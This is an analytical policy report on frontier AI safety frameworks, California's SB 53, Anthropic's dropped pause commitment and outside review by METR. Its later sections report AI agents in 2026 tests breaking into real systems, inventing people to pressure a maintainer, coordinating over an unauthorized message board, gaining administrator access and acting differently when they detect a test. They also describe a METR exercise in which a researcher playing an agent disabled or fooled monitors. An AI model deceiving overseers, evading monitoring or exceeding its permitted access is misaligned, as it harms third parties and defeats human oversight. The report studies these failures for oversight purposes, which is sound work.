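### Two disputed releases

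Two releases in February 2026 show how hard it can be to prove that a company broke its own framework. Gallagher describes both for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies.

OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which was its first model rated "High" for cyber capability. The critics say the company's Preparedness Framework also required safeguards against misalignment at that rating. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

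OpenAI defended itself by saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and thezvi both concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, since a model that can't carry out long plans has fewer ways to cause harm on its own. But OpenAI also said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. Its reading made the safeguards depend on an ability it couldn't reliably test for, so the uncertainty reduced its duties. For known biological weapons, Anthropic did the opposite and assumed that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold. OpenAI could have made the same assumption about long-range autonomy, or clarified the wording before any model reached the "High" rating.

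OpenAI disclosed the possible mismatch itself, which a company that only wanted to look compliant might not have done. But if the attorney general sued over such a case, OpenAI could argue that its interpretation was reasonable. That argument is easier to make the vaguer the framework is, so SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

The other dispute concerns Google's February 12 update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about them, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had run additional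 safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model since the update. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

New evaluations seem to have been due even if the critics are wrong about the underlying model and Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The score had more than doubled, and spending more computing power on each answer can make an unchanged model more dangerous. A puzzle test is little evidence about weapons, but Google's promise covered any material increase in performance. If Google completed the evaluations before the launch, it kept that promise, and the remaining complaint is that it didn't publish them. SB 53 wouldn't necessarily resolve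 this, since developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide when a modified model needs a new report.

A more precise promise makes violations easier to spot. In August 2025, xAI pledged not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so xAI risked only embarrassment. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. xAI may have worked to make the model more honest, or it may have been content to get just under the limit, but anyone can compare the score with the pledge.

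### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause the model's development and deployment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the commitment always had an escape clause for cases where competitors went ahead without similar protection. The clause was in a footnote, and many people believed the promise was firm.

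In version 3.0, released on February 24, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. It kept its existing safeguards for chemical and biological weapons as a minimum, but turned its more demanding requirements, such as protecting model weights from states, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also introduced the Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding.

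Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, so Anthropic could not expect them to make competitors adopt the same safeguards. And some of the higher requirements might be impossible for one company to meet alone. RAND considers the top level on its security scale "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will require help from national security agencies.

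Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason for it that is more relevant to box-ticking. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because crossing certain thresholds would have required a commercially devastating slowdown. Karnofsky didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

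To see how such an incentive works, suppose a company thinks there is a probability p that its model has crossed a threshold. It expects a harm of H if it ignores a real crossing, and responding would cost it C. It gains from responding when p × H is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/H. If H is 100, the company should install a new filter that costs 5 once p passes 5%, but it would wait until p passed 80% to begin a long pause that costs 80. If biology results suggested a probability of 30%, it would install the filter but refuse to pause, although the evidence is the same.

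This fits Anthropic's history. In May 2025, it activated stronger safeguards against weapons misuse without being sure its model needed them, and it later described the cost as reasonable. The calculation also assumes the company estimates p honestly. People who know that an estimate of 30% could stop the company's work may look harder for reasons to make it 10%. The employers in New York had a similar problem, since an honest audit could leave them worse off than no audit.

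The critics think Anthropic broke a promise. Gallagher calls the company's policy the strongest safety commitment any frontier company had made, and argues that it failed because it applied only to Anthropic. Gallagher also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let its promise appear more binding than it was.

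GovAI researchers Williams and Freund were also rather negative at first but became more positive after studying the changes. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind its competitors if it had to pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because a company relying on the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot. They had also thought Anthropic was unlikely to actually pause. But they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their promises without adopting anything like the Risk Reports.

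Openly dropping the promise to pause was more honest than keeping it and finding reasons never to apply it, but people who relied on the promise have reason to trust the next one less. Karnofsky's point about incentives doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop the pause, because it could have let someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. The stronger argument for dropping it is that a company pausing alone might lose its lead without making the world safer.

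A bad finding now has less effect than Anthropic's old policy promised. The company must explain the risk and its decision to continue. If that decision depends partly on how little risk Anthropic adds to the risk from its competitors, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. These steps could lead Anthropic to change its decision, but they don't require it to.

SB 53 would probably not have prevented Anthropic from revising its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic used a different document to comply with the law, and a company can revise even the framework the law requires if it publishes a justification.

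### What the laws have improved

The examples of xAI and Anthropic also weaken the claim that legal duties cause box-ticking. xAI found an exception to its own limit when no law enforced that limit, and Anthropic gave commercial and political reasons for its revision. Critics of OpenAI and Google could only have complained without SB 53, which lets an attorney general bring a case if the evidence is good enough.

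The laws also apply to companies that didn't sign the voluntary commitments in Seoul. A new developer that passes California's computing threshold has to publish a report when it releases a model. Large developers have to address the risks of internal use as well as public releases. OpenAI's frontier documents cover manipulation again because of the EU's Code, though they set no threshold for it.

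SB 53 also protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers or violations, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. This could help reveal whether a company follows its framework in practice, because the people who run the tests know whether managers read the results, while outsiders may see only that a policy exists.

Supporters of this approach see its flexibility as a strength. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026; lead writer Scott Singer) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. On this view, even a weak framework is useful, because legislators can see what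 is missing and require it next time. This works only if the published documents are accurate and governments use what they learn.

State AI laws require a modest amount of paperwork from frontier developers, although opponents such as the R Street Institute warn that these laws, including New York's, will bury technology companies in it. California would require 11 documents, plus any incident reports, from a large developer that released six frontier models in a year: one review of its framework, six release reports and four summaries of internal risk. Preparing these documents properly takes much more work than writing them, but a serious developer would need to do most of that work anyway.

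The template may soon spread further. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists the three state laws along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would apply the state approach nationwide and add other provisions, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. National rules could end some of the differences in deadlines and penalties, but if they copied California's, companies could still choose how much to promise.

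Duties are least open to box-ticking when the company doesn't choose their content, as with deadlines for reporting incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and a developer that takes 16 has broken the rule, however it worded its framework. But companies still have some room for interpretation. One kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates "materially increased risk". If an agent switched off an alarm during a test and hurt nobody, the developer itself would have to decide whether the agent had been deceptive and whether the risk had materially increased.

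## Has compliance work on current risks drawn attention away from frontier risks?

Staff who spend time on bias audits have less time to test for dangerous capabilities, so work on current risks could leave too few people working on frontier risks. The evidence that this has happened is weak. Europe's standards committees were so short of experts that their managers postponed new projects, but it is unclear whether any of those projects concerned frontier models. Critics more often make the opposite complaint, that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm. Survey experiments found little sign of this distraction in public opinion, though they can't show how institutions spend their money.

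### Two opposite complaints

The argument that work on current risks crowds out work on frontier risks depends on some resource being fixed. Suppose a company has ten people who review models before release, and a new law on hiring tools takes up four of them. If the company can't add reviewers, it has six left for everything else, including pathogens and cyberattacks. Work on current risks could also take up an executive's time, a regulator's inspectors or a committee's meetings.

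Crowding out also requires people who can do both kinds of work. An auditor who compares recommendation rates usually can't grade a plan for growing a virus, so giving that person more bias audits takes very little away from frontier testing. Managers, lawyers and software engineers can move between subjects more easily, so any crowding out is most likely to affect them.

Ziosi and colleagues find that the use of established risk management for frontier AI "remains comparatively limited". That would fit the argument that compliance work on current risks has drawn attention away from frontier risks, but they mostly blame unsettled science and methods that fit frontier AI poorly, not competition for staff.

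Some well-known critics make the opposite claim, that attention to frontier risks distracts from current ones. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The same year, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* for focusing on the real harm AI causes instead of "end-of-humanity hype". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but accepted that catastrophic risks can't be ruled out.

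*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls this the "Distraction Argument" and says the resources at stake are talent, funding and attention. *Whose Safety?* (2026) offers some evidence about research. It covers 2,182 AI safety papers, none of which names Black communities, and argues that safety is overtaking ethics in the mainstream venues. But only 28 of the papers, or 1.3%, deal with catastrophic risk, so work on that risk can't be what is taking up most of the space in those venues. Most of the papers concern model behavior, such as bad outputs or vulnerability to jailbreaks. Some of that work also helps against weapons misuse, so 1.3% probably understates the share of research relevant to frontier risks.

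### What 10,800 people thought after reading headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with another 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

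Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are and how much impact they would have. On a scale from 1 to 5, headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

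One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, people who had read those headlines rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The earlier result was therefore probably a fluke, though a small effect remains possible.

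These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because a manager with one vacancy can't hire both a bias auditor and a virologist, while a reader can worry about both kinds of risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

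The same data could help test whether news about current harms lowers concern about catastrophe, because one group read only about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi's article focuses on the existential headlines, but they have published the data, so other researchers could make the comparison.

### Staff, managers and regulators

How work on current and frontier risks competes for staff inside a company would depend on how the company organizes it. Microsoft runs its frontier checks as an addition to its general responsible AI program, so a backlog of ordinary reviews could delay a frontier one. Google and Anthropic have separate frontier policies, so the two kinds of work would compete for budget instead. But the same engineers may run both kinds of test even when the policies are separate.

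A company's total spending on "safety" wouldn't settle the question, because it can include work on child protection, jailbreaks and pathogens. A company could double the total while cutting its work on weapons. The length of published reports is a crude alternative measure. In Anthropic's September 2026 system card, the section on catastrophic risks is much longer than the one on bias. A page can summarize an afternoon's work or several months of it, so length doesn't show how much staff time each subject received. Still, the difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that bias work has left Anthropic too busy to study catastrophic risks.

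Regulators are short of staff. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the European Commission gained its powers over frontier developers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks after those powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

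However, a small team doesn't prove that other work took its staff. National regulators, not the AI Office, will receive organizations' fundamental rights assessments. The EU's timetable also favored frontier risks, since lawmakers postponed those assessments but not the Commission's power to fine frontier developers. Job applicants rejected by a biased tool will therefore wait longer for that protection than the public waited for enforcement against frontier developers. Lawmakers postponed the assessments largely because the technical standards weren't ready.

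### What standards committees spent their years on

Standards bodies provide better evidence than companies because they publish lists of their projects. The main international standards committee on AI is SC 42, which ISO and IEC run jointly. At its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, it resolved to include societal concerns in its program, according to ISO/IEC's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024).

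By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and was developing another 48. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the major ones. They cover subjects such as data quality, unwanted bias, robustness and environmental sustainability, and no title mentions frontier models. Some could still be useful for frontier risks, including guidance on the risks of generative AI and a series on testing. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that Singapore has proposed an addition to that series, which would standardize benchmarking and red-teaming for generative systems, and that the committee considered the proposal in April 2026.

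The European committee, JTC 21, belongs to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. In May 2023, the Commission asked these bodies for standards to support the AI Act by April 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) shows that the deadline moved to August 2026 and that the committee expected to deliver its first standards in the second half of that year. Companies will use the standards to show that high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, comply with the Act.

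The clearest sign of crowding out came on September 30, 2025, when the board that oversees JTC 21 postponed every new proposal not directly linked to the Commission's request, even though it acknowledged that some met a market need. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that the pause would last until the public consultation on the requested standards was complete. Work on high-risk systems therefore did delay other projects, but the newsletter doesn't list them, so they may have had nothing to do with frontier models.

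The shortage also hurt work on current risks. Two weeks later, the board asked for a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) states that the group's members would be experts who were already active, so the measure added no new people. ETUC's December edition reports that Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a lack of technical expertise. The committee had also set aside a catalogue of AI risks to finish its main risk management standard sooner.

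JTC 21 might not have worked on frontier models even if it had plenty of experts. According to the news service MLex, the Commission chose to test its Code of Practice for general-purpose models before starting on standards for them. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds that robustness standards leave general-purpose models "largely uncovered", and the Commission's choice explains this gap at least as well as a shortage of committee time does.

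The people who know most about frontier models were mostly absent from these meetings. Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, and some said that companies such as OpenAI were largely absent. These companies have no tradition of writing international standards and little incentive to learn how, and they prefer faster-moving groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. If OpenAI's biologists were never going to join the committee, the committee's work on bias did not draw their attention away from frontier risks.

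The committees also could not easily have added frontier specialists. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, and others complained that new members reopened questions that were nearly settled. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal standards bodies should concentrate on well-established problems and leave cutting-edge tests to industry groups and government institutes. On this view, committees are right to spend their time on bias, but the division of work succeeds only if the other groups handle the cutting-edge tests and share the results. Roberts and Ziosi found that links between standards bodies and government AI institutes appeared weak.

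A formal standards project devoted to frontier risks began in the United States in 2026, about two years after companies signed the Seoul commitments. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), published in June, invited people to help write a framework for the "unique risks" of frontier AI, including biological and cyber threats. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop. If the American project takes as long, its framework will appear between December 2027 and June 2029.

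### When one process serves both

Work on current risks and work on frontier risks don't always compete. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people should generally assume that claims that one worry distracts from another are false. That goes too far for a company with a hiring freeze, but some processes do address both kinds of risk. In research, for example, *Mind the Gap!* notes that ethics researchers want systems to be transparent and safety researchers want to understand how models work internally, so both groups have to deal with the same opacity.

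Logging is the most practical example. ISO and IEC are developing a standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for recording events in any AI system, and JTC 21 has been following it as part of its own program. An investigator looking into a rejected job application needs to know which version of the tool scored it and what information the tool received. They would need the same sort of record for an agent that broke into another company's servers, with the agent's commands in place of the applicant's details. SC 42 is also working on a common set of data for reporting AI incidents, which could cover both cases.

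Current and frontier risk work can also share reporting lines. A company organized like Microsoft doesn't need a second system for getting a warning to the managers who control a launch. Sharing reduces administrative work, but a company with excellent logs and a clear reporting line still needs someone who can recognize a dangerous virology answer.

A shared process can also fail for both kinds of risk at once. If a company used one flag, like the one behind Anthropic's lapse with contractors' traffic, to decide which conversations to monitor at all, a single mistake could leave both harassment and weapons work undetected.

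### Data that would show displacement

None of this evidence measures displacement directly. To do that, researchers would need to know how many people worked on each kind of risk before and after demand for current-risk work increased. They would also need a comparison with similar companies.

Suppose a new law on hiring tools leads a company to raise its current-risk staff from 40 to 50, while its frontier staff grows from 20 to 21. Similar companies not covered by the law keep 40 people on current risks and increase their frontier staff from 20 to 25. Although the first company's frontier team grew, it has four fewer people than it probably would have had without the law, so adding ten people for compliance displaced about four from frontier work. If the team had also reached 25, there would be no sign of displacement, and a higher number would suggest that the two kinds of work support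 each other.

The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk systems makes it possible to test whether easing compliance work frees people for frontier work. If compliance was holding back frontier work, developers that sell high-risk systems in Europe should have moved more people to frontier testing after the delay than developers that don't. Just comparing the number of frontier testing staff before and after the delay would be misleading, because the Hugging Face break-in and the Commission's new powers gave every frontier developer a reason to expand that work in the same months. There are also so few frontier developers that one company's reorganization could distort the comparison.

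A much simpler record would help show whether work on current risks has displaced work on frontier risks in the standards committees. CEN and CENELEC could publish the proposals that their board postponed in September 2025, with the number of experts who had volunteered for each. A postponed proposal on frontier models that had a group of experts ready to start would be a documented case of displacement.

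## Can outside reviewers tell a working process from a paper one?

Developers write most of the public evidence about their own safety processes, so readers need someone else to check it. Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in that evidence, including a case where a company's conclusion was probably right but its data didn't support it. They have been less useful for finding unnoticed failures. When AI agents attacked real people and companies during tests in 2026, security monitoring and searches of old records revealed much of what had happened. There are also very few outside reviewers, and they depend on companies for access.

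### Three reviews of one promise

Suppose a company promises to test every six months how much its best model can help someone make biological weapons, and to strengthen its safeguards if the score reaches 60. It already has a filter for dangerous biology questions. It tests the model on January 10 and July 8, gets scores of 48 and 52, and changes nothing. Outsiders could review this process in three ways.

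| Review | Question | Result for the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural review | Did the company do what it promised? | Pass: it tested on time and a manager signed the results |
| Evidence review | Do the results support the conclusion? | Fail: the July test left out software that the model can now use |
| Attack test | Does the protection work against someone trying to defeat it? | Fail: testers raised the score to 66 and got past the filter in two days |

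The procedural reviewer needs only the dates and signatures. An evidence reviewer would also read the tests and notice that the company connected the model to laboratory software in April but tested it without that software in July. The score of 52 is therefore weak evidence about the product customers now use. The model may still be below the threshold, but the company hasn't shown that it is.

Attack testers would try to prove the company wrong. They could also test the evaluation itself by secretly giving the company's staff a version of the model trained to hide its knowledge of biology. If the staff report a low score and notice nothing, their six-monthly test would not detect a model that hides its abilities. The testers can measure how often the staff catch problems by planting several of them. If the staff catch 20 out of 20, the testers can be 95% confident that the staff would catch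 at least 86% of similar problems. The figure doesn't apply to kinds of problems the testers never thought of.

A good process can also fail a procedural review. In 2024, Anthropic finished its evaluations three days late and explained that its staff had used the time to draw out the model's abilities better. A procedural reviewer would have recorded a breach, although a test done on time would have produced weaker evidence. Procedural reviews are still worth having, because they are cheap and a company that skipped its July test would have no evidence to review.

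### What METR found at Anthropic

The yearly outside check in Anthropic's frontier safety framework is a procedural review. A review of the evidence in the company's Risk Reports is required only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public version of the report also leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

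A critical review may also come too late to change the current decision, though it could change the next one. Under the policy, Anthropic sends outside reviewers a report within a week of sending it to the board, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers a report.

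Anthropic has arranged several reviews that its policy didn't require, all by METR. For the pilot in October 2025, METR read drafts and obtained more evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions, which probably improved the report but make it harder for readers to know how good the original was. For two reviews in 2026, METR published one assessment of the original report and another of the revised version.

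The first of these concerned whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But it doubted that Anthropic's tests for misalignment were sensitive enough, because the model might behave better when it detects a test. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

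The second covered automated research, where Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". If METR had seen only the report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A reviewer who checked only whether each step had been done would have found a completed survey and a published report.

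The latest disagreement is more important. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with good access can therefore dispute a company's judgment about a threshold, which few readers of a public report could do.

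METR also ran an attack test in which one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing an AI agent trying to escape monitoring. According to METR (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Anthropic could not have learned this from an audit of its monitoring policy.

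### Paid auditors and invited reviewers

A company that wants an ISO certificate normally chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who often refuses certificates may lose clients to a more lenient competitor, which is one reason accreditation bodies supervise auditors. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes METR as saying that it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the July break-in. But METR needed OpenAI's invitation, and a company that dislikes a review can decline to invite the reviewer again.

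Anthropic's policy tries to limit reviewers' conflicts of interest. Neither the reviewing organization nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people must not have a close personal relationship with anyone there. Reviewers' revenue, reputation and success should not depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. METR's independence is clearer on fees than on reputation, because much of its influence comes from its access to these companies.

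Control over the published text also matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have removed any passage or vetoed the whole review, but did neither. By November, improved terms allowed METR to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material.

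Anthropic then used its right to remove text from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it has less reason than Anthropic to play down the danger, but readers can't check its reasoning.

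METR recommends that the whole industry adopt periodic outside assessments of how developers use AI internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and gave METR more direct access and editorial independence than it had in its earlier work. The Decoder reports that METR has also proposed that companies systematically log misbehavior by their agents and investigate the root causes of the most serious cases. Ideally, independent researchers would run those investigations, or at least review them. The investigations would add something certification audits lack because they would start from a known failure instead of a list of procedures.

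### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a serious failure of its own in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Agents acted against real people or organizations in nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

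A fairly ordinary process should have prevented this. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A rule like Canada's, which requires departments to update an impact assessment when a system's functionality changes, would have made AISI reconsider. AISI also had a warning on July 21, four days before the first attack, when it reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A procedural review would probably have passed the exercise anyway, because internet access was AISI's standard practice.

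General security monitoring found the attack only on the fourth day, when it flagged data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. AISI stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no system designed to monitor the agents while they worked. It later planned an independent review by METR.

Anthropic took much longer to find its own failures. On July 30, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems in three incidents during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but an outside evaluator had left it on by mistake. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* identifies the evaluator as Irregular and reports that the same mistake let OpenAI models hack a real target.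 A basic check before each test, such as trying to open a public website from the test environment, would probably have revealed the error.

Anthropic had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. The search missed one set, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Preparing for an outside review exposed a gap in the company's own search before METR had examined the records.

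The January incident also weakens part of METR's review of Opus 4.6. METR wrote in March that its confidence in its conclusion rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. By then an early version had already attacked real systems, but nobody discovered this until August. The attack happened in a test with safeguards off, so METR's point about public use still holds. But a lack of known incidents is weak evidence if nobody has searched the records properly.

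METR's doubts about the misalignment tests turned out to be more justified. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it later saw in Mythos 5. In one incident, the model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether the setting was real, but it has now added one. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

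Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation, given in July, that the incidents were closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the targets as simulated. When Anthropic later edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the setting look more real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's new monitoring programs would have missed this attack because it accepted the same written reasoning. This makes METR's attack test less reassuring, because that test suggested monitors would catch an agent once they could read its notes. However, Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, caught such behavior reliably.

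The two organizations published separate studies of the British incident on October 23. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person. This didn't reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. A model's stated principles, like a company's written policy, can be a poor guide to what it does. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were in a test, so their improvement is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

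OpenAI let outsiders investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents had used an unauthorized message board to coordinate the attack. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice when they needed more data. They could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down.

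According to noze, the agents discovered one another through an internal store of software packages and later gained administrator access to it. Security audits normally cover limits on who can change a shared system, but OpenAI's list of certified products doesn't include its research systems, so its auditors may never have looked at the package store.

### What California is adding

The Record reports that the incidents led policymakers to ask about liability, disclosure standards and whether companies can contain their agents. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published on November 10, is a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Singer and co-authors explain that the law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and then has public bodies check their claims.

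The state still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports, among other choices that affect how much anyone can check. A procedural reviewer can hardly fail a company whose framework promises only "regular testing". If the framework specifies the interval, the tools the model may use and the score that would delay a release, a reviewer can find a breach and an attack tester can try to beat the score. The Carnegie group also recommends that California strengthen the supply of outside evaluators and make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

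Eight days later, the state published more ambitious recommendations. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards itself, and companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These are proposals, but the governor has already signed two related bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

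ISO certificates and the yearly audits in Illinois both check a company against rules it largely wrote itself. State standards would fix this weakness and make procedural reviews more valuable, because passing one would mean the company had met a limit someone else had set. But the standards would have to be good, and the state would need people who can write them.

The proposal for shutdown plans could lead to attack tests, because it would require companies to have "verified" plans. An inspector can't tell whether a plan works just by reading it. A better check would be an unannounced drill in which the inspector times staff as they try to stop a group of agents that has copied itself to several machines.

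### Cost, secrecy and too few reviewers

Good reviews are expensive. The Hugging Face investigation covered 18 days of activity and used about $400,000 worth of AI at list prices, which OpenAI provided. OpenAI can easily afford that, but a company with a few dozen staff could not, and California's proposal would set baseline standards for all AI developers. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. One way would be to require procedural reviews of all developers but attack tests only of those whose models are near a dangerous threshold.

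Companies also worry that reviewers will leak secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. METR is an obvious target because it holds confidential evidence from four frontier developers. Reviewers can reduce the danger by working on a company's premises, as they did at OpenAI, but the company then has more control over what they see and for how long.

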